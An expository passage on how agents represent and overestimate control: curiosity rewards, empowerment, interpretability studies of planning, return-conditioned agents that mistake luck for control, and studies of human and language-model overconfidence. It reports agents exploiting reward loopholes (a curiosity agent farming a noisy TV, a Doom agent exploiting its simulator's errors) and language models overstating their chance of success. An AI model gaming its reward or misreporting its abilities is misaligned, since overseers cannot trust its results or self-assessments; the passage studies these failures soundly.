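An agent can also learn to pick out the parts of its surroundings that respond to its actions. Engineers first wanted this for *curiosity*, an extra reward for encountering things the agent can't yet predict. The reward encourages exploration because it disappears once the agent has learned how a place works. But an agent that comes across a television showing white noise can never predict the next frame, so the reward never runs out and the agent may watch forever. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*.

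Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, proposed a solution that works as follows:

1. A network condenses each observation into a short list of numbers, called *features*.
2. An *inverse-dynamics model* receives the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training adjusts the features to improve these guesses.
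3. A *forward model* receives the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The curiosity reward is its error.

If the picture shifts to the left, the agent probably turned right, so the features need to record the shift. White noise looks the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't help identify the agent's action. Training therefore doesn't lead the features to record the noise, and the forward model no longer has to predict it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent rewarded only for this kind of curiosity got through a large part of the first level.

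Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that can affect the agent but that it can't control, such as a car driven by someone else. It isn't clear that their method achieves this, because the car often won't help to guess the agent's last action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warned in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the features might miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

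Burda and colleagues also compared agents on 48 Atari games. Curious agents scored better than random play in 75 per cent of the games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70 per cent with features from an untrained network. Using features that pick out what the agent affects added little, at least in these games.

The problem is more serious if the agent has a remote control. *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (2020) describes an agent that can switch a television to a random channel and does so repeatedly to collect the reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that inverse-dynamics features don't prevent this. A change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the features record what is on the screen, but the forward model can't predict which channel will come up.

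The agent can decide whether the channel changes, but not what it changes to. Similarly, in Kenny's example, a person can draw a card from a face-down deck but can't choose to draw a red one. Inverse-dynamics features encode that an action made a difference, but control also requires the agent to be able to choose which difference it makes.

### Counting the futures an agent can choose

Klyubin and colleagues introduced a measure in 2005 that does take account of this. They called it *empowerment*. It is the maximum *mutual information* between an agent's actions and its later states, and mutual information is the amount that someone who saw the later state would learn, on average, about which action the agent had taken. For a single step from state *s*, the formula is:

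E(s) = max Σₐ p(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ [P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)]

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing action *a*, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that *a* leads to state *s′*, and P(s′ | s) is the overall probability of reaching *s′* when the agent chooses according to p. The maximum is over all choices of p, and the result is in bits.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and every move works unless a wall blocks it.

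- In an interior cell, the five actions lead to five different cells. Anyone who sees where the agent ends up can tell exactly what it did, and its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.
- In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying. There are only three different results, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.
- In a cell from which every action sends the agent to a random place, the final position reveals nothing about the action. Empowerment is 0.

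The corner shows why the definition needs a maximum. If the agent chose all five actions equally often, it would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. The mutual information reaches 1.58 bits when the agent chooses its actions so that the three results are equally likely.

The cell with random exits matters most for the argument from imagination. If the grid has 100 cells, an agent there might be in any of them a moment later and can picture itself in each one, but it has no choice about where it goes. An agent in the corner can reach only three cells but has some choice about which one.

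Empowerment depends on the actions an agent could take, whether or not it takes them (*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, 2014). An agent that always stays in the same interior cell still has 2.32 bits of empowerment. Similarly, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the maximum in the formula as a way to score the state, not as a prediction of anyone's behaviour.

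*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) defines *effective empowerment* to measure how much influence an agent actually uses. It is the mutual information between the agent's actions and future states, averaged over the states the agent meets when it follows its own policy. An agent that never moves would score zero, because an action that never varies carries no information.

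Maisy's safe shows a limit of the original measure. If the only results that count are "open" and "closed", she has one bit of empowerment, because one sequence of digits opens the safe and all the others leave it shut. Someone who knew the combination would also have one bit. Empowerment therefore corresponds to what Schwarz calls opening the safe effectively, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent knows which action to choose. Anna would likewise have full empowerment with the faulty booking system that always swapped the quiet and noisy carriages, even before she found out about the swap.

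The measure can also miss real effects. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines the measure by what the agent's own sensors later pick up. If a robot flips a switch that turns on a lamp in a room it never sees, the lamp adds nothing to the robot's empowerment.

Engineers can use empowerment as a goal for an agent. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), an agent that maximises empowerment in a deterministic world moves to a state from which it can reach the most future states within a set number of actions. On the grid, it would leave the corner. To find such a state, the agent or its designer has to calculate the result of every action. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard method as too slow for a robot to use while it is working and proposes a faster approximation. If the calculation relies on a learned world model, any errors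 in that model will carry over into the result.

### Looking inside networks

Designers build in masks, affordance classifiers and empowerment, but researchers have also looked for signs that networks learn to represent future actions without being designed to. They mostly use three methods. A *probe* is a small program trained to read some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *activation patching*, researchers replace some activations with those from another input and see whether the answer changes. In *steering*, they shift the activations in a chosen direction.

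A successful probe shows only that the agent's internal state contains the information. Someone who knew Anna well could predict from her yawning that she would go to bed early, even though a yawn isn't a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. When a probe can read information about later text from a model, the model may be anticipating that text, or the information may just help it produce the current word.

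In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They used puzzles with a single best line of play. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy. Patching the activations for the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In these positions, information about a later move therefore helped to produce the earlier one.

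In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play without being given a world model. They used probes to find concepts useful for planning, followed plans as they formed in the agent's activations, and changed its behaviour by altering those plans. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time, as one would expect if the network uses that time to plan.

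In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Certain sets of activations form a map for each direction. A high value at a place on the map means the agent will push a box in that direction if one is there. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and puts negative values at obstacles.

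In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. They found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes that study as qualitative and tests many models with simpler methods. It reports that steering can change the rhyme a model uses, and that this kind of planning occurs in models with as few as a billion parameters.

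Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them.

The disagreement may come partly from the methods. Steering shows that researchers can push a model into producing a rhyme, but it doesn't show whether the model was already relying on information about that rhyme. Patching is a better test of whether it was.

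A plan should also affect what comes before the planned word. A writer who intends to end on "accountant" has to put "an" in front of it, and a good rhyme needs a line that leads up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that activity representing a planned word such as "accountant" caused Qwen-3 models to write "an" rather than "a", and that larger models did more of this kind of planning. In rhyming couplets, steering changed the rhyme in the larger models, but even these seldom planned far ahead. The evidence is therefore stronger that models fit a small word to the one that follows than that they write a whole line towards a chosen rhyme.

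### Alternatives or only a plan

An agent could represent its future actions without representing any alternatives, just as a train timetable shows where the train will go but not where else it could have gone. Much of the evidence is consistent with this. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with one best line, so their probe may have been detecting the line the network was about to follow.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same engine's network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Cruz also gives evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves.

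Sometimes the chess network doesn't play the line it has represented. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network "forgets" and concludes that learned preferences for certain moves override its look-ahead. In these cases the network apparently represents a better option but doesn't take it, so the represented line can't be just a record of what it will do.

The rhyming words are also good evidence that the model represented alternatives, since "habit" was active before anyone suppressed "rabbit" and the model could switch to it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and preferred one. Both words could have been active just because they rhyme with the first line.

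The Sokoban networks come closest to the forward chaining Yudkowsky described. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the connections between the maps encode how each possible action changes a position. These connections are part of a learned world model and cover moves the agent will not make. Bush and colleagues thought their agent's method strongly resembled a search that extends many paths at once from both ends. Such a search normally drops some of the paths it follows, so the network probably represents parts of routes the agent never takes.

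Even so, the agent may not be able to follow a path that appears in the activations. The network removes a path that meets an obstacle, but only if it can observe the obstacle. If an engineer made a wall invisible, the network would presumably extend a path through it.

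## When a trained agent mistakes luck for control

A Sokoban network may work backwards from a target, but every push on its path still has to move a box to the next square. Some other agents skip the steps in between and predict which action usually came before a good outcome in recorded data. This works well when actions determine outcomes. When chance also plays a part, such an agent may pick an action that led to the good outcome only by luck.

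### Asking for a high return

The best-known agent of this kind is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and never practises the task. At each step of a recorded run, a program adds up the rewards still to come, and the network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and that total. In symbols, it learns p(action | state, return). When the agent later has to act, nobody knows the return yet, so the user supplies one:

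1. The user picks a high target return.
2. The network predicts which action the recorded agent would have taken in this state, in a run that went on to earn that much. The new agent takes that action.
3. The program subtracts the reward received from the target and goes back to step 2.

Researchers call this *return conditioning*. Conditioning on a fact means considering only the cases where it holds, which here are the runs that earned the target return. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller and simpler network matches the Decision Transformer on most of the standard tests of simulated movement, so the method's success seems to come from the conditioning, not the type of network. But Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the usual tests involve little or no randomness.

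Suppose an agent has a single choice. A safe action always pays 1. A gamble pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.5 on average. The training data contain 1,000 runs, half of each kind:

| Action | Runs that returned 0 | Runs that returned 1 | Runs that returned 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Gamble | 450 | 0 | 50 |

All 50 runs that returned 5 were gambles, so if the user asks for 5, the agent will always gamble. Its return will average 0.5, which is half that of the safe action and less than the 0.75 average of the recorded runs.

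Setting the target to 1 would make the agent always play safe here, but choosing a target the agent can reliably reach doesn't always prevent the problem. In an example from Paster and colleagues, three actions are equally common. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The agent can always get 1 by choosing the first action, yet a third of the runs that reach 1 used the bad gamble. An agent that copies those runs averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17.

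### Why more data does not help

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a run which returned 5 was a gamble:

P(gamble | 5) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

This is correct, because nobody can earn 5 without gambling. But the same rule applies to the luck. A gamble normally wins with probability 0.1. Among gambles that returned 5, the probability of a win is:

P(win | gamble, 5) = (1 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 1

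The method selects the runs that returned 5, so it keeps only gambles that won. The agent can copy the decision to gamble, but the outcome is random each time, and nine gambles in ten will lose. A million recorded runs would include about 50,000 that returned 5, and all of them would still be gambles. More data would improve the estimate of which actions usually preceded a return of 5, but the agent needs to know what a gamble usually returns.

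Paster and colleagues confirmed this with a simplified version of the number puzzle *2048*. A return-conditioned agent trained on all five million recorded steps did no better than one trained on 5 per cent of them.

The gamble does give the agent a little control, because choosing it gives the agent a 10 per cent chance of earning 5, up from zero. Anyone who looked only at the winning runs would put that chance at 100 per cent. The agent can choose whether to gamble but not whether it wins, much as someone in Kenny's example can choose to draw a card but not to draw a red one.

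Paster and colleagues also proved when return conditioning is reliable. Roughly, an agent trained in this way can consistently meet a target if and only if

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, target met)

where the history includes the agent's latest action. In other words, learning that a run met the target must tell us nothing more about how chance turned out. Deterministic games always pass this test, because the history already fixes the next state. The gamble fails it, since the chance of winning is 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right.

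### Conditioning and intervening

An agent could avoid the mistake by conditioning on each action and comparing the average returns, which are 0.5 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action. These averages are trustworthy because the recorded agent chose at random. Suppose instead that the recorded agent had inside information and gambled only when it knew it would win. Every recorded gamble would then have returned 5, but an agent without that information would still average 0.5 by gambling.

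The agent needs to know what happens when it *intervenes*, meaning that it brings the action about itself, whatever led others to take it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the difference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert but has no access to what the expert knew. It then has to choose a box itself, and it picks box 1 at random. With "do" marking an intervention, the two probabilities are:

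- P(prize | box 1) = 1, because the expert found the prize whenever the expert opened box 1.
- P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is.

If the model uses the first figure, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

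Experience may not correct the error. In their second example, the best of a slot machine's five arms pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model imitating the expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any one other arm, to a third. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one. The odds on arm 3 therefore double after a loss.

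Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs when it conditioned on its own pulls, but was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three when it treated them as interventions. Three runs are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains why the model settled on a wrong arm.

They argue that return conditioning fails in the same way. The user chooses a target return, such as 5, but the model treats it as information about the situation, as if somebody had reported that the return will be 5.

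Language models can make the same error, because they predict each word from text that includes the words they have already produced. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues invented a conversation in which a fast-food assistant claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction, and later repeats the claim. The example shows what could happen if a model gave its own sentences as much weight as a well-informed person's. It predates today's assistants, so it isn't evidence about them.

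To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose having the expert present during training. The model predicts what the expert would do and acts on its prediction. The expert then reveals the right action, and training raises the probability the model gives to that action, not to the one it took. The model therefore learns in situations that its own uninformed choices produced. Recordings alone don't allow this, because they don't show what the expert would have done after a different choice. Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings alone as an open problem. They add that the delusion hardly matters when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as a label on each box would.

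### Grouping runs by what the agent did

Paster and colleagues proposed a repair that needs only recordings. Their method, ESPER, replaces the return of each run with the average return of similar runs:

1. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups. A second network tries to predict the next state from the history and the group label, and training penalises the first network whenever the label helps. To keep the first network from putting every run into one group, training also rewards labels that help to predict the agent's actions.
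2. A third network learns the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and the group's average return, in the same way as a Decision Transformer.

In the gambling example, ESPER would penalize a group of "runs that won the gamble", because the label reveals how chance turned out, but not a group of "runs that gambled". It should therefore end up with one group that averages 0.5 and another that averages 1, and a user who asks for 1 will get the safe action. No group averages 5, so 5 no longer looks like a sensible target.

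Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their three-action gamble, *2048* and Connect Four. The Connect Four opponent had a 20 per cent chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and some of the recorded runs came from a player who always used that column and so depended on that failure. They also tested conservative Q-learning, an established method that estimates the average return of each action and keeps its estimates low. The highest possible average return was 1 in every task.

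| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gamble | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| *2048* | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about the Decision Transformer's average at Connect Four, which its text puts at no more than 0.2. ESPER did better than either figure. The result for conservative Q-learning on the gamble shows that learning from recordings doesn't by itself lead an agent to count on luck. A method that averages over chance before comparing actions avoids the problem.

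If ESPER's second network predicts the environment poorly, it can't detect that a label reveals luck. Training two networks against each other is also unstable, and different training attempts may sort the same runs differently. Paster and colleagues tested only returns as targets. Averaging makes less sense for other targets, such as a picture of the desired result.

### Keeping chance out of the target

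Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, identified further weaknesses in ESPER. ESPER checks whether a label reveals the next state, but not whether it reveals a random reward. It may also blend two quite different ways of acting if they have the same average return.

Their own method describes each recorded run with a code, z, which is a list of numbers. The policy learns to predict actions from the history and z. Training pushes two quantities towards zero:

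- MI(reward; z | history, action)
- MI(next state; z | history, action)

MI is mutual information, which empowerment maximises between actions and later states. Here it must be zero, so that z can contain information about what the agent did but not about chance. In the gambling example, z can encode that the agent gambled but not that it won.

Another network learns to predict the average return for each code z. To choose an action, the program draws many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted average. Yang and colleagues proved that the agent will then earn the predicted return on average if the data reflect the environment's true probabilities and the networks make no errors. Real networks do make errors, and the highest of many estimates is more likely than the others to be too high, so in practice the agent will probably earn somewhat less than predicted.

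The simplest test had two arms. In one version, the better arm paid out 90 per cent of the time but made up only 10 per cent of the recorded pulls, while the worse arm paid out 10 per cent of the time and made up the rest. In 1,000 recorded pulls, each arm would produce about 90 wins, so an agent that conditions on winning chooses the two arms equally often and wins half the time. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result in every version.

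The researchers also used FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice and may slide sideways. When the recorded player made random moves 30 per cent of the time, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well. At 70 per cent, the Decision Transformer did little better than an agent that simply copied the recordings, but Dichotomy of Control still played reasonably well. In simulated robots with added noise, Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, and by more on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid body.

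Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the problem of *stitching*, which means combining the good parts of different runs. If one recording shows a quick way to the station and a slow way onward, and another shows the reverse, the best route appears in neither.

### Optimism without a target

A related mistake can arise when nobody asks for a particular return. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes an approach called *control as inference*. It assumes that every step of a future run turns out to be "optimal", and then infers which actions the agent probably took. The probability that a step counts as optimal is e^r, where r is its reward. If V is the value of the next state and E is an average over chance, the value of an action is:

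Q = r + log E[e^V]

The usual formula, r + E[V], agrees with the exponential one when the next state is certain, but under chance the exponential formula gives the best outcomes far more weight. For the gamble, log(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰) is about 2.76, although the average payoff is only 0.5, while the safe action is still worth 1. (To make e^r a probability, one would first subtract 5 from every payoff, which doesn't affect the comparison.) An agent that chooses actions in proportion to e^Q will gamble about 85 per cent of the time.

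Levine calls such values optimistic and the resulting behaviour risk-seeking. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and infer only the actions. The gamble then has a value of 0.5 and the alternative a value of 1. The agent still gambles about 38 per cent of the time because this approach also favours some variety in its actions.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat its own choices as luck. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, imagine a race with two routes. The ridge route is fast, but it has a fork with one branch leading to the finish and the other into a chasm. The forest route always reaches the finish, but it is slower and counts as a success with probability 3/4. A model assumes that runners choose at random at every fork, so it gives the ridge a success rate of 1/2. Conditioned on success,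 it takes the ridge only 40 per cent of the time, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4.

But at the fork, the same conditioning would make the agent choose the right branch every time, so the ridge would never fail. The model has treated the agent's own later choice as luck. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining such a model on its own runs reduces this error and improves its return. In the race, one round of retraining would raise the ridge's share from 40 to about 47 per cent, and further rounds would raise it more.

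### Learning from successful answers

Developers now commonly train language models by conditioning on success. They sample many answers from a model, keep those that pass a check, and train the model to produce more like them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that this method is mathematically the same operation as return conditioning, with success in place of a high return. He reports the method's use in several systems, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

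Russo proves that the exact version of the method never lowers the success rate, even when chance is involved. This is consistent with the gambling example, where the target of 5 was a poor definition of success. Suppose instead that a run's chance of counting as a success is one-fifth of its return. Safe runs then succeed 20 per cent of the time and gambles 10 per cent. Two-thirds of the successes are safe runs, so an agent that imitates the successes earns 0.83 on average, up from 0.75 in the data. If only runs that return more than 4 count as successes, the agent always gambles and its average falls to 0.5.

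Strict thresholds can still be useful if they aren't too strict. In Russo's example, one slot-machine arm reliably pays about 0.9, and 99 others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or close to 1. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable arm better than the faithful definition of success does. A very high threshold favours the volatile arms, because only they often pay nearly 1.

The faithful definition may also have very little effect. If two arms succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, one round of imitation raises the overall success rate only from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

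Luck matters less when a language model only writes an answer. Each word the model chooses becomes the next word of the text, so copying the choices in a successful answer reproduces the answer. Language-model agents that search the web or negotiate with customers are more like a gambler copying a winner's bets, because the same action can lead to different results. For example, developers who trained a trading agent on only its most profitable runs could teach it to take risks that had paid off by luck. Russo's results are mathematical and don't measure how often this happens in agents now in use.

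### Errors in a learned simulator

An agent may also appear to succeed because of a mistake in its world model. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a version of the video game *Doom* in which the player must dodge monsters' fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside this imitation. The approach is attractive partly because learned simulators can run faster than many ordinary training environments, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes in its account of the experiment.

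In early tests, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing during some runs. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, explains that such a policy usually leads to situations that are unlike the training data and that the simulator gets wrong. The agent could control the monsters' fire in the simulator but not in the game.

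When the simulator's randomness was set very low, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent usually got a perfect score of 2,100 there, but in the real game it did worse than a player making random moves, who averaged 210. Its perfect score was not evidence of control even inside the simulator, because any other policy would have scored just as well. More randomness made the simulator's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the simulated game impossible to learn.

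*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how far such errors can be avoided. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their true values. In the gambling example, a model that puts the chance of winning at 0.15 is wrong but harmless, because it values the gamble at 0.75 and still ranks the safe action first. A model that puts the chance at 0.3 values the gamble at 1.5 and wrongly ranks it above the safe action.

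The paper proves that when an agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, almost every imperfect model reverses the true order of some pair of policies. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and models that rank them all equal. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find a reversed pair, or that the agent will lose much if it does. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before reversals larger than a chosen size become possible.

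Some researchers deliberately make world models too favourable. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds a small bias towards good outcomes to encourage exploration. In Atari tests, this raised a standard agent's average score from 821 to 948 in *Alien* but lowered it slightly in *Assault*. A strong bias harmed performance. A small bias can help because the agent keeps playing the real game, and each result worse than predicted becomes new data for its model. New data wouldn't help the return-conditioned gambler in the same way, because its losing runs return 0 and so don't affect which action it predicts for a return of 5.

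## When people and language models overstate what they can do

The agent that always gambled never stated how likely it was to win, so its mistake showed only in its choices. People and language models can put their expectations into words, and researchers can compare the words with the results. How they do this depends on the statement. On Monday evening Anna might make four statements about Tuesday's nine o'clock train:

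- "I will catch it." This predicts success. Anyone can check such predictions by counting how many come true.
- "Whether I catch it depends on me." This claims control. To check it, one has to compare mornings when she chooses to board with mornings when she chooses to stay behind.
- "I have bought my ticket." This reports an action, and a receipt would confirm it.
- "I can stop thinking about work on the way." This claims control over her own state of mind, and other people have little to check it against.

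She may be right about one and wrong about another. If the crowd from the earlier example pushed her aboard, the first would be true and the second false.

### Tickets, lights and a cursor

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it back, compared with $1.96 for people who had been given one, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer called this an *illusion of control*. A high price is only indirect evidence of this illusion, because someone may want to keep a ticket she picked without thinking it more likely to win.

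The effect has also been hard to reproduce. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, cites four failed replications from 1995. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 more experiments, with 10,825 participants, in which choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted. *Click’n’Roll* describes a test that gave participants a financial reason to answer honestly. The test separated control over how a gamble plays out from control over which gamble to take, and found no evidence of the illusion.

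In other experiments, researchers ask people directly how much control they have. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button that might or might not influence a light, and asked how much influence it had. The correct answer is the chance of the light coming on after a press minus its chance without one, which is the measure of control used in the example of Anna and the crowd. If the light comes on 75 per cent of the time either way, the answer is zero. According to *Moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, students who were not depressed tended to overestimate their control, while depressed students judged it fairly accurately.

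The claim about depression has not held up well. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested it again with two groups of participants. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in the first group, and symptoms predicted no particular bias in the second. The article adds that researchers dispute whether these tests were direct replications.

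People seem to overestimate their control more when the light comes on more often. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports a study in which people who had no control judged their control to be greater when the outcome was more frequent. This was true of both patients and a comparison group with fewer depressive symptoms.

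*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* suggests that how often people press may also matter. If a light comes on 75 per cent of the time whether or not anyone presses, someone who presses on 80 of 100 occasions will see a press and a light together about 60 times, while someone who presses on 20 will see this about 15 times. Neither has any control, but the more active person sees many more coincidences that could be mistaken for it.

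*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes one set of experiments in which people overestimated their control only when the light was frequent and the pauses between trials were long. Suppose a student presses the button on 20 trials and holds back on 20, and the light comes on in 15 of each. If she also counts 60 stretches of waiting between trials, when the light always stays off, its frequency without a press drops from 75 per cent to 15 in 80, or about 19 per cent. The button now seems to make a large difference. The paper treats this as an accurate judgement of what the student experienced. But she couldn't press during the pauses, so they give her no evidence about what a press would have done.

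People can also be wrong about what they did. In 1999 Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a computer cursor together over pictures of small objects. One was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The other person was more inclined to say she had intended the stop if she had heard "swan" through headphones a few seconds earlier. Apparently, thinking of an event just before it happens can make people feel that they caused it.

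*A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* describes a mistake about timing. Participants quickly picked one of several options before the experimenters highlighted one at random. When the highlighting came soon after participants thought they had chosen, they reported having picked the highlighted option more often than expected by chance. The highlighting must have influenced some of the choices, or at least the reports of them.

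### Calibration and discrimination

When asked how likely it is to solve a task, a language model can answer with a percentage. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if the things it rates 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. One sign of poor calibration is overconfidence, measured as the average prediction minus the success rate.

*Discrimination* means giving higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random estimates score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

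The two measures can come apart completely. Suppose that three models each solve 40 tasks out of 100:

| Model | Estimate for tasks it solves | Estimate for tasks it fails | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 50 points | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 49 points | 1.0 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 0.5 |

Model B's estimates are far too high, but a user who knew its record could give it only the tasks it rates at 95 per cent. Model C is not overconfident, but its estimates don't help a user choose tasks.

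### Three experiments on predicting success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both properties. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in a single attempt, and separately attempted each task. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, because those models could otherwise solve a task before giving their estimate.

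Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failure would have serious consequences. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their estimates distinguished successes from failures better than chance. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at making this distinction, but among the Claude models, overconfidence fell and discrimination appeared to improve as general capability rose.

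The second experiment penalized overconfidence. A model received a series of nine contracts and could accept or decline each. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, adjusting the set slightly for two models released later. They ran all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks.

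Half of all contracts were winnable. A model would break even by accepting every contract or by declining every one, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract. The model could still read earlier contracts and their results, along with instructions describing acceptance followed by failure as a sign of overconfidence.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its discrimination did not improve, but its estimates were already better than chance, so the contracts it still accepted were more often winnable. For example, a model that accepts half of its contracts and completes 60 per cent of those earns 10 cents for each contract offered.

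Several other models also learned to decline more often, but all of them remained overconfident. Their average predictions stayed above 50 per cent after they had failed about half the time. Unlike the return-conditioned gambler, these models were given their losses and an explanation of what those losses meant, but some still made little use of them.

The contracts also help address a doubt about the whole method, that a model's stated percentage might have nothing to do with how it acts. Barkan and colleagues found that each model fairly consistently accepted contracts above some level of stated confidence and declined those below it. The models were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence could lead them to turn down many contracts. Their decisions made sense given their estimates, which were too high.

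In the third experiment, ten models worked on real software repairs from a collection called SWE-Bench Verified. Each had up to 70 *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running a command. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task.

Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at discriminating between those tasks and the ones they would fail. Their confidence then rose gradually on the tasks they went on to fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

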